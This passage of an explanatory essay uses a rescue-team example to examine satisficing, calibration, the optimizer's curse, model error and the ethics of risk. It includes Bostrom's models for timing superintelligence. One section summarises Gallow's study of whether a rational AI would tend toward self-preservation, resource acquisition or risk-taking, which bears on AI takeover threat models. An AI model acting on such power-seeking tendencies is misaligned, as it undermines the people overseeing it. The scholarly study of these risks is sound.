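where s is the crew's 99.66% chance of surviving ten minutes. This gives R = 96.4%. If the team already has the north road as a 95% plan, different standards have these results:

| Lowest chance of success the team will accept | Average time spent searching | Overall chance of a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 95.0% |
| 96.4% | 55 minutes | 96.4% |
| 99% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 93.2% |
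| 99.9% | 33 hours 20 minutes | 59.7% |

A team that insists on 99% does worse than one that leaves immediately, so satisficing doesn't make an agent moderate. As Schmidtz points out, a satisficer can have wildly ambitious ideas about what is satisfactory.

The calculation required the team to know how good the undiscovered routes were likely to be. Schmidtz thinks people often lack this information, and that getting it may not be worth the effort, as when choosing toothpaste. In his view, someone who instead accepts a roughly optimal stopping point is satisficing about when to stop.

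His main argument for satisficing is that people have more than one goal. A *local* optimum is the best result in one part of life, such as housing, and a *global* optimum is the best result for life as a whole. Finding the best possible house may take so much time from work and family that the buyer's life as a whole goes worse. Buyers can limit their search by setting a deadline, a standard for an acceptable house, or both. A buyer with only a one-month deadline would keep looking all month, even after finding an acceptable house on the first day. A buyer who also had a standard could stop that day and spend the remaining time on something else.

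Schmidtz suggests that standards are most useful when people know exactly what they want and when the difference between a satisfactory option and the best one matters little. Knowing a lot about the alternatives is a reason to look for the best one. Standards can also change during a search. A buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may decide that the standard was too low.

The rescue team knows exactly what it wants, which favours setting a standard. But the difference between a 95% and a 97% chance of saving the crew matters a great deal, so the team has a good reason to stop at 95% only if searching further would take too long or probably wouldn't turn up a better plan.

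### Passing over a better plan

A team that stops searching gives up only the chance of finding a better plan. In his 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*, the philosopher Michael Slote goes further, arguing that an agent may sometimes reject a better option it already has. For example, a house seller might immediately accept a good offer even though they could wait a few days for a higher one without cost or risk. Slote thinks the seller may simply be modest in what they want, and that this can be rational. Similarly, someone may want to be a really fine lawyer like her mother without wanting to be the best lawyer she could be.

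Schmidtz responds by imagining that the seller receives two offers at once, for $200,000 and $210,000. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory can't be a reason to choose the smaller offer over the larger. The seller prefers the larger offer, and whatever makes it better is also a reason to take it. Philip Pettit made the same objection in 1984.

Slote also argues that rational people don't need a reason for every choice. For instance, someone might take a blouse from the closet without being able to explain why she chose it. Schmidtz agrees that she may sensibly choose on impulse if she is late for a train, but points out that she isn't knowingly rejecting a better blouse. He also suspects that Slote's seller seems reasonable because turning down a good offer is risky in real life. If so, our approval of the seller is poor evidence about a case without that risk.

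The objection is very convincing when the team knows that both roads are open. Both roads meet a 95% standard, but the south road gives the crew a better chance of survival and has no added drawback. If 100 teams took the north road instead, about two more crews would die.

In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker argues that many defences of satisficing are really about people who have a competing reason not to take the best option. A team that wants the best possible chance of a rescue might still take the north road because using the south road would mean stealing someone's truck, and the team also cares about the owner's rights. Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for an agent that knows all its options and how they rank, and chooses a lesser one purely because it is good enough.

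According to Tucker, nobody has yet given a good argument that satisficing in this sense is appropriate. But he thinks the main objection to it also fails, because it assumes that a reason to choose the better option *requires* the agent to choose it unless something else counts against it. Some reasons might only *justify* a choice, making it appropriate without making the alternative inappropriate. Suppose you can have either 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and one. Both would leave you very well off, so the extra unit might justify choosing the larger amount without requiring it. But if the smaller amount would leave you badly off, you would be required to choose the larger one.

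Tenenbaum notes that defenders of satisficing generally claim only that it isn't irrational. He describes a general rule that sets a threshold for each group of options and permits any choice at or above it, even if a better one is available.

The rescue is a difficult case for this position, because giving up the extra two percentage points lowers the crew's chance of survival. The position is more plausible if both roads are certain to save the crew and the south road merely has a nicer view. The view gives the team a reason to take the south road, but it would be strange to call the team irrational for taking the other one.

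Bradley (2006) argues in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that moral theories that permit satisficing face a further problem, because they all permit people to bring about a less good outcome in order to prevent a better one. In the rescue case, a second team might be about to leave by the south road. If a 95% chance is good enough, the first team would be permitted to send the second one home and take the north road itself. This seems much worse than failing to look for the south road.

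### Why an agent can't wait for the best plan

The objection to Slote applies when an agent is comparing options it already has. John Pollock, who devised the example of the ever-improving wine, argues that an agent often can't find a best plan to compare them with. His argument in *Against Optimality* starts from the observation that agents have to choose whole plans, not single actions. Suppose a truck rated for one ton has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once may damage its springs but still be better than any other single trip. Two trips are better still if there is time, but an agent that compares trips one at a time won't choose them.

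An agent can always add to a plan, however. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivery to office 1 is worth 10, delivery to office 2 is worth 9, and recharging the robot's battery is worth 5. Going to office 2 and then recharging is worth 14, more than going to office 1 alone. Going to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, but the office 2 plan could be worth even more with another errand added. If an agent may adopt a plan only when no competing plan is worth more, it may never adopt one.

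One response is to compare plans for the whole of the agent's life, since these can't get any longer. Pollock replies that an agent able to distinguish just 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. But if the number of possible plans is finite, at least one of them must still be best, even if nobody can find it.

Pollock's own example shows that people can sometimes find a best plan without considering every situation. A table holds 300 blocks, and each removed block earns $100. Pressing a block's button costs $2 and removes the block unless it is greasy, in which case the press works only 10% of the time. Half the blocks are greasy. The player gets 300 presses and can pay $1 between presses to see which blocks remain. A standard representation of this problem has more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge, but people quickly see that they should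 press each button once and never look. The first press of each button earns $53 on average, and pressing again for a block that is still there would earn only $8. A large number of situations therefore doesn't prove that the best plan is out of reach, although few real problems are this regular.

Pollock proposes that agents should keep improving a *master plan*, which combines all the plans they have adopted but not yet carried out. The value of adding a new plan P to a master plan M is

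MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) − EV(M),

where EV is expected value and MEV is marginal expected value. A change can also remove plans. For example, a robot truck that finds cheaper petrol should add the new stop and delete the old one. Pollock considers any change rational if it raises the expected value of the master plan. The agent starts with an empty plan, keeps improving it, and acts on the best version it has when the time comes.

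Any plan that is better than doing nothing is acceptable for the moment, but the agent should replace it if it finds a better one. This differs from Simon's satisficing, in which a plan must meet a threshold. If a successful rescue is worth 1, adding the north road to an empty master plan raises the plan's value by 0.95. When the team learns that the south road is also open, switching adds another 0.02, so it should switch.

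Pollock therefore agrees with Pettit about cases where the agent already has a better plan. He rejects only the demand that, before acting, an agent establish that no better plan exists. His approach also removes the difficulty with the office robot, because the robot can add recharging to either delivery. The robot still maximises, but only over the changes it has thought of, not over all possible plans.

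The theory has no rule for when to stop improving a plan and start acting on it, so the crew could die while the team keeps making small improvements. Pollock says an agent should use its best plan so far when it has to act, but this helps only if something determines when it must act. The team can solve this by making its departure time part of the plan, so that it judges ten more minutes of planning like any other change to the plan.

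### Do rational agents tend towards certainty?

All these arguments assume that we know what the agent wants. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a rational agent without knowing that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing about artificial superintelligence, argues that highly intelligent agents with very different goals would probably use similar means, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Gallow tests this claim and finds little support for most of Bostrom's list, but does find a tendency to prefer choices that leave less to chance.

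Gallow's imaginary AI, Sia, chooses the act with the highest expected utility, weighting how well each possible world would satisfy Sia's desires by how probable that world is if Sia performs the act. The values of the worlds are random and independent of one another, with the same average for every world and an even spread above and below it. If there are only two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one has a certain outcome and the other is a gamble.

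The tendency appears when there are three or more acts. Gallow now assumes that the values follow the same bell-shaped normal distribution for every world, and that no two acts can lead to the same world. The chance that Sia will choose an act then increases with

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²).

If an act could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is an average of several random values, so it tends to be near the middle. If an act has a certain outcome, its expected utility is a single random value, which is more likely to be extreme. That act is therefore more likely to have the highest expected utility of the available options, but also more likely to have the lowest.

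Suppose one act has a certain outcome, another has two outcomes with probabilities of 95% and 5%, and a third has two equally likely outcomes. Under Gallow's assumptions, Sia's chances of choosing them are 35.1%, 34.3% and 30.6%, respectively. Replacing the 95% gamble with a certain outcome would make little difference to these chances.

This tendency isn't a demand for guaranteed success, because an act that is certain to fail leaves as little to chance as one that is certain to succeed. Similarly, a 5% chance of success has the same score as a 95% chance. Sia also gives no extra weight to certainty. If we knew Sia's desires, we could work out which act had the highest expected utility, and it might well be the riskiest.

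The result also depends on the assumption that the AI's desires are random. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks it is reasonable to object that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. Even if desires are random, an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. Gallow concludes that the tendencies in the paper give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to existential catastrophe.

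Gallow also finds a tendency to wait, but it comes from having more choices later. Suppose Sia can take one of 100 prizes, with a new one available each day, and taking a prize ends the game. If Sia commits to a plan at the start and is equally likely to choose any of the 100 plans, there is a 99% chance that it will wait on the first day.

The same tendency can lead Sia to take serious risks. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. If Sia is equally likely to choose any plan, it will probably play, because most possible plans begin with a round of roulette.

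## How far can a near-certain estimate be trusted?

If a failed attempt would harm only the crew, the rescue team should leave now rather than wait five hours, provided that leaving now has more than a 90.4% chance of success. An estimate of 95% is less than five percentage points above that threshold, so the team needs to know how often plans that people rate at 95% succeed.

### How often confident people are right

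People are *well calibrated* if the things they call 95% likely happen 95% of the time, and so on for every other probability. A single estimate can't show this, so researchers collect many. In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people were wrong far too often about answers they were virtually certain of.

A much larger study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), supports the same conclusion. It surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements about international affairs was to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than all other countries together. Most officials gave percentages, but some chose from a list of phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain".

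Friedman also cites the Good Judgment Project, in which more than 2,000 volunteers forecast geopolitical events. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can’t forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts made by professional economists since 1968.

| Who made the judgements | Stated confidence | How often they were right |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 95% | About 85% |
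| National security officials | 90% | 57% |
| National security officials | "Almost certain" | 68% |
| National security officials | Complete certainty (0% or 100%) | Less than 75% |
| Economic forecasters | 100% | About two thirds |

If the rescue team is as overconfident as the Good Judgment volunteers, its 95% estimate means a chance of about 85%, and it should wait the five hours. It should leave at once only if the wait is longer than about eight hours, rather than the two and a half hours that a true 95% chance would imply.

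The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the two average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. A team could look for the same bias by asking half its members how likely the plan is to succeed and the other half how likely it is to fail.

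These results don't justify marking down every 95% estimate by ten points. The officials were answering a survey, and they would presumably take more care over a real decision. In an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made as part of their work, the analysts were underconfident. According to Liberty Street Economics, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, economic forecasters judge their uncertainty fairly accurately for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not beyond.

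How overconfident people appear also depends on the questions they are asked. Egan (2024), in *The UK is overconfident*, gave 30 true-or-false statements to each of 2,024 British adults, who were 83% confident on average and 68% correct. But those asked about Benedict Arnold were only 78% confident on average, while 88% of them knew that he was not a US president. A quiz full of such questions would make the same people look underconfident. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration and the coherence of subjective probability judgments*, a psychology article, notes that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers draw questions at random from a natural setting instead of picking tricky ones.

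Even the wording of a question can make a large difference to how far an estimate can be trusted. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern describe a study that asked people for ranges with an 80% chance of containing the right answer. The ranges contained it 39% of the time when people gave them directly, and 57% of the time when they gave the two ends as separate estimates.

Some groups are well calibrated. Egan lists weather forecasters, expert bridge players and the "superforecasters" who did best in the Good Judgment Project, and suggests that regular, unambiguous feedback helps. Training can also help, though perhaps not enough. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence before they took the survey. Their average squared error was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read about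 it. Both groups did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything, which would have scored 0.250.

The rescue team can best judge how far to trust its estimate by checking its own record. Of 100 past plans that it rated 95% likely to succeed, about 5 should have failed if the team is well calibrated, and about 15 if it is as overconfident as the volunteers.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates that are right on average can still mislead a team that picks the route with the highest estimate. A route can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the team has overrated it, and usually both are true. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

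Suppose three routes each have a 90% chance of success, and the team's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest of the three estimates will average 92.5%. With ten such routes, it will average 94.6%, although the routes are no better. The team will usually leave at once, even though waiting five hours would give the crew a slightly better chance.

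The earlier advice about searching for a better route assumed that the team learned each route's real chance of success. But if the team sees only estimates, a longer search turns up larger errors along with better routes.

The effect is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one is more likely to be chosen on its merits. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with a simulation. It contained an error, and their 2007 correction changed the figures but not the pattern.

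Their remedy, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism", is to use Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In the simplest case, this means moving each one towards the average for options of its kind. If x is the estimate, m the average for similar routes, τ the standard deviation of the routes' real chances and σ the standard deviation of the errors, the adjusted estimate is

m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

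With m at 90% and both standard deviations at 3 points, an estimate of 96% becomes 93%. If the team has studied every route equally well, this adjustment doesn't change the routes' ranking, but it can still change the choice between leaving and waiting. If some estimates are less precise than others, the ranking can change too. A 96% estimate with a typical error of 6 points falls to 91.2%, while a 94% estimate with a typical error of 1 point falls only to 93.6%.

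### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is the risk if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this condition matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. If X is the failure and A means that the analysis is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw.

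Serious flaws in the reasoning behind an estimate are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. The flaw can be in the background theory, the model built from it, or the calculation. Before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the Earth, Lord Kelvin calculated that it was 20 to 40 million years old. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

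One of their cases concerns a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had used an argument with about 30 steps to calculate that its chance of destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion. The formula needs a separate probability of failure for when the analysis is wrong, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

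*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A judge can learn very little from such a number, because the chance of an error in the physics is so much higher.

Ord and colleagues agree that, for risks in general, doubt about an estimate could just as easily mean that the risk is lower, but a risk of one in a billion can't get much lower. Nobody can rule out every mistake, but they argue that this is no reason to avoid even dropping a pencil, because not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two doubts cancel out.

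### Doubting the guarantee as well

The same cancelling matters when an agent compares a near-certain plan with a guaranteed one. Suppose the rescue team has a plan with a stated failure risk of 1%. There is a 5% chance that its analysis is flawed, and a 30% risk of failure if it is. The real risk is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%.

Now suppose the analysis behind the guarantee has the same 5% chance of being flawed, with the same consequence. The failure risk of the guaranteed plan is

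0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.5%.

The guarantee is still safer, but its advantage has shrunk slightly, from 1 percentage point to 0.95. With the crew's 2% chance of dying each hour, the longest wait worth making depends on which plans the team doubts:

| What the team doubts | Chance of success now | Chance after waiting, if the crew survives | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 99% | 100% | 30 minutes |
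| Only the plan for leaving now | 97.55% | 100% | 74 minutes |
| Both plans | 97.55% | 98.5% | 29 minutes |

The team's decision hardly changes if it doubts both plans equally, but if it doubts only the plan with a stated risk, it becomes willing to wait more than twice as long. This mistake is easy to make because people are more likely to question a stated risk of 1% than the word "guaranteed".

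The estimate and the guarantee need not be equally doubtful. For instance, a guaranteed plan that doesn't need exact probabilities has fewer ways to be wrong. If that reduced the guarantee's chance of a flaw from 5% to 2%, its risk of failure would be 0.6%, and the longest worthwhile wait would be about 56 minutes.

The hardest number to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit, is the 30% chance of failure if the analysis is flawed. If that chance were only 3%, the plan's real risk would be 1.1%, and if it were 100%, the real risk would be 5.95%. Even a rough estimate is enough to tell when refining the plan further would achieve little. Cutting the plan's stated risk from 1% to 0.01% lowers the real risk only from 2.45% to 1.51%, because 1.5 points of it come from possible flaws in the analysis, which improving the plan doesn't fix.

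### A hundred near-certain choices

An agent that often acts on near-certainty will eventually fail. If a hundred independent choices each have a 99% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%.

This figure doesn't justify a different decision for a hundred separate crews. On average, one crew dies if every team leaves immediately, and nearly ten die if every team waits five hours for a guarantee. The chance that all hundred crews survive the wait is only about 1 in 24,000, so even someone who cared only about a perfect record should want the teams to leave immediately.

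The decision changes if the outcome depends on every choice succeeding. A plan with a hundred independent steps that must all work has a 36.6% chance of success if each step has a 99% chance. To reach 95% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

It also changes if one failure ends the series. Suppose a team expects to carry out 100 missions, and a failed attempt would destroy it. Always leaving at once will save about 63 crews on average, because the team will probably not survive to the last mission. Always waiting five hours will save about 90, if waiting keeps the team safe. The value of a failed attempt, f, should include the loss of all the crews the team would have saved later, and that loss is largest on early missions. The team should therefore wait on the first 90 missions and leave at once on the last ten.

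These figures assume that the failures are independent, which they aren't if every choice relies on the same analysis. With the 5% chance of a flaw from the example above, a hundred choices would lead to 2.45 failures on average, whether they shared one analysis or each had its own. The chance of no failures would be 34.8% with a shared analysis and 8.4% with separate ones, but a flaw in the shared analysis would cause about 30 failures.

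Repetition can also reveal such a flaw. After one failure, the chance that the analysis is flawed rises from 5% to 61%, since flawed analyses account for 1.5 of the 2.45 percentage points of failure risk. After ten straight successes, it instead falls from 5% to about 0.2%. An agent that survives its first failure should therefore review the analysis before choosing again.

### What a wait has to find out

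Waiting reduces model error only when it produces evidence that would look different if the model were wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a model's predictions about smaller, more common events, having other people repeat the calculation, and looking for separate arguments that reach the same answer. They also suggest setting up a "red team" to argue that the danger is real.

Suppose a second group of experts can examine the rescue plan. If it had a flaw, they would find it 80% of the time, and they would never report one by mistake. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 5% to about 1%, and the plan's failure risk falls from 2.45% to 1.3%. If they find a flaw, the team can wait for good weather instead, which gives the crew about a 90% chance even after five hours (leaving aside any doubts about that guarantee). Because the review can change the decision, it is worth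 doing if it takes less than about 26 minutes.

The review would add almost nothing if the second group used the same outdated map as the first. Watching the sky for five hours wouldn't reveal a landslide either, but calling someone who drove the road that morning might.

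## When is near-certainty not enough morally?

Even if the rescue team's 95% estimate is sound, someone bears the 5% risk of failure. So far this has been the crew, who gain most from a rescue, and sometimes the rescuers. Acting now is harder to justify if the risk falls on people who gain nothing from the plan and never agreed to it, or if failure would be a catastrophe for everyone.

Someone who objects morally to taking such a risk may want certainty, a higher chance of success than the break-even formula requires, or a fairer distribution of the risk. It helps to know which, because waiting for better odds won't satisfy a person whose objection is that the wrong people bear the risk.

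### When failure would end humanity

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) weighs delay against the risk of human extinction. An advanced civilisation could settle other stars, so each second of delay wastes energy that could have supported people. Bostrom estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. If lives last about a century, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

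This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of their energy, while extinction would waste all of it. Let P be the chance that humanity survives to settle the stars, L the number of years they will last and D the length of a delay. If the value of the future is proportional to the time left, a delay that raises P by one percentage point is worthwhile when

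(P + 0.01)(1 − D/L) > P.

If L is a billion years, the delay can be as long as 10 million years when P is 99% and nearly 20 million years when P is 50%.

The argument justifies waiting for a much higher chance of success, but not for certainty. By the same reasoning, reducing the risk by one in a million justifies a delay of only about 1,000 years, so at some point humanity should go ahead even though a little risk remains.

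Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living and that it is a loss if they never begin. He also assumes that value adds up across people, so one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are happy too. Finally, he assumes that a benefit doesn't count for less because it comes later. He says the last two assumptions can be relaxed to some extent. But the figure of 10 million years is very sensitive to discounting. With P at 99%, even a discount rate of 1% a year would reduce it to about one year.

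The figure also depends on the wait being safe. If each year of delay carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from some other cause, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting only about 100 years.

### People who would die during the delay

Almost everyone now alive would die during a 100-year delay. This matters most on a *person-affecting* view, under which people who exist or will exist anyway have priority and failing to create more is no loss. Bostrom explained in 2003 that, on such a view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, by perhaps 40 years on average. If advanced technology could greatly extend those lives, people alive today would also have a strong reason to want it soon.

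Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this view to AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, and the only alternative is never to launch. Launching then raises life expectancy if

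(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x is below about 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

The choice changes if people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the initial risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which research reduces it. The number of years a person can expect to live if the launch is at time t is

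(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. The total is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

As with the best point to stop checking, this level doesn't depend on the initial risk, which affects only how long to wait.

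| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In one of Bostrom's examples, the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Discounting future years by 3% lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with years of life raises the best wait to just over a year.

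A later version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows down again. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause after the system is ready lasts between about 4 and 16 months in seven of eight such scenarios, and in the eighth it is best not to pause. Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly and being prepared to pause before deploying it fully, though he says that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

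How long to wait depends heavily on whose losses count. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's 2026 model is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. On the assumptions of his 2003 paper, with resources that last a billion years, the best wait is about 169 years, when the risk is about one in 100 million. If waiting carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, the best wait is about 59 years, and the remaining risk is about 0.1%. Binder also considers humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He notes that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks.

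People alive now would also disagree about the best time. By the formula above, with the risk falling by 10% a year, people with ten years left should accept a 48% risk, while people with 60 years left should accept only 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But launching early for their sake would expose the young to a risk that isn't worth taking for the young themselves.

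An average also doesn't show how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The model therefore gives the same value to a launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill 19% of people and save the rest. Many people would find the second plan monstrous. Someone who cares about future generations might think the first is even worse, because it could leave no survivors. People who object to the second plan because it is unfair want the harm distributed differently, which a better average can't provide.

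### Duties not to kill

According to *deontological* moral theories, some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a dilemma for absolute duties, such as a duty never to kill an innocent person. If an act is wrong whenever it has any chance of killing someone, almost everything is wrong, including driving to a stranded crew. But if an act is wrong only when it is certain to kill someone, almost everything is permissible, because the results of our acts are never completely certain.

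Giving the duty enormous weight doesn't solve this. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) considers a theory that treats killing as infinitely bad. Any act with some chance of killing then has an expected value of minus infinity, so careful driving is no better than murder. Another theory ranks the duty above every other consideration. Like planning rules that put probability first, it justifies any sacrifice for the smallest reduction in risk, so the agent may never leave home. Both results follow because neither theory allows any benefit to justify even the smallest risk.

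An obvious repair is to set a threshold of certainty, but Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in 2006 that this gives inconsistent results when acts are combined. Suppose you may shoot an attacker if you are at least 95% sure that the attacker is guilty, rather than acting under a delusion, for example, but not otherwise. If there are two attackers, and each is independently 96% likely to be guilty, you may shoot the first and you may shoot the second. But the chance that both are guilty is about 92%, so you may not shoot both.

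Under another version of the threshold, agents should ignore any possibility that is too improbable. Barrington imagines two commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building. The commanders must ignore possibilities below 0.3%. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. This possibility is above the threshold, so he may not fire. If Doris's missile malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people inside and the other with 101. Each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and may fire, although her test is just as dangerous as his.

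Barrington's own theory, Filtered Maximization, has two stages. The agent first rules out acts that carry too much risk of violating a duty, given the probability and severity of the violation. The agent then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. In Barrington's example, a killing has a value of −10 million and the limit is −1,000. An act therefore passes the first stage if it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person, or a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing two, so neither Boris nor Doris may fire.

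This requires a higher threshold that no benefit can override. With these numbers, an agent is not permitted to take a 1 in 9,000 chance of killing one person, even to save a million others. Defenders of absolute duties may accept this, but many people will find it far too strict.

Combined acts can also cause problems for a limit on risk. If the agent considers acts one at a time, two acts that each have a 1 in 15,000 chance of killing someone are both permissible, although together they exceed the limit. If the limit instead applies to everything the agent does, everyday activities soon reach it. Barrington supposes that driving a safe car to work has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. At that rate, a commuter would reach the limit after 100 trips.

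### Knowing what you are doing

Tenenbaum thinks it is a mistake to multiply the badness of violating a duty by its probability. In his view, duties apply to what people do intentionally, and what people can do intentionally depends on what they know. Suppose you have a duty to serve vegetarian food to vegetarian guests. If you don't know whether a guest is vegetarian, you have to find out. Once she tells you, you know, and asking her friends too would waste time. The duty requires knowledge, which ordinary evidence can provide, rather than absolute certainty.

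When you can't get this knowledge, your options are different kinds of act, such as endangering someone or exposing them to a trivial risk, and different rules apply to them. Perhaps you may endanger someone only to achieve something very important. Stopping a murderer could justify a high-speed chase, but getting an apology from a driver who cut you off could not.

The stakes can also affect what counts as knowledge. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, a llama's owner knows that it doesn't spit, so he lets children pay to pet it. He then learns that one child is so allergic to llama saliva that it would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. Tenenbaum says that the owner should now turn her away, and arguably no longer knows that the llama won't spit. In practice, this works like a threshold of certainty that rises with the possible harm.

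Tenenbaum accepts that each act in a series can be permissible even though the whole series is not. Suppose you sometimes bring your dog to work, where an unknown colleague has a severe allergy. The colleague would be in danger only if the three of you were stuck in a lift together, which is very unlikely. If you become the lift operator and bring the dog every day, the total risk is significant. Tenenbaum argues that you may bring the dog occasionally but not every day, because bringing it every day is a different act with its own moral status.

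This is a sensible verdict on the dog, and it makes Jackson and Smith's result look less paradoxical. But you can't work out from the theory how many trips with the dog are too many. A rescue service would have similar trouble using it to decide how often its teams may take a small risk with other people's lives.

### Harming people and failing to save them

Suppose snow blocks the road to a crew of two. The rescue team can clear it with explosives and be certain to get through, but the falling snow has a 1% chance of killing a hiker. If the team waits five hours for a plough, there is a 9.6% chance that both crew members will die. Blasting leads to 0.01 deaths on average and waiting to 0.19, so an agent that only counts lives will blast.

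Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. If the team blasts and the hiker dies, the team has killed the hiker, but if it waits and the crew dies of cold, it has only failed to save them. The team should still blast unless it counts deaths it causes as more than about 19 times as bad as deaths it allows. Giving extra weight to deaths it causes therefore raises the threshold for blasting in this case, but would require certainty only if that weight were infinite. Barrington's example limit of 1 in 10,000 would forbid blasting no matter how many people the team could save.

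Weighting harm more heavily also makes less difference than one might expect in Bostrom's choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, because the possible gain in life expectancy is so large. If years of life lost to the launch count ten times as much as years gained, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 77%. If they count a hundred times as much, it is still 25%.

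It can also be unclear whether a delay harms people or merely fails to save them. A company that doesn't build a life-saving technology fails to save the people who die without it, but a government that stops the company from building it is arguably closer to harming them, because it prevents someone else from saving them.

### Consent, compensation and fair chances

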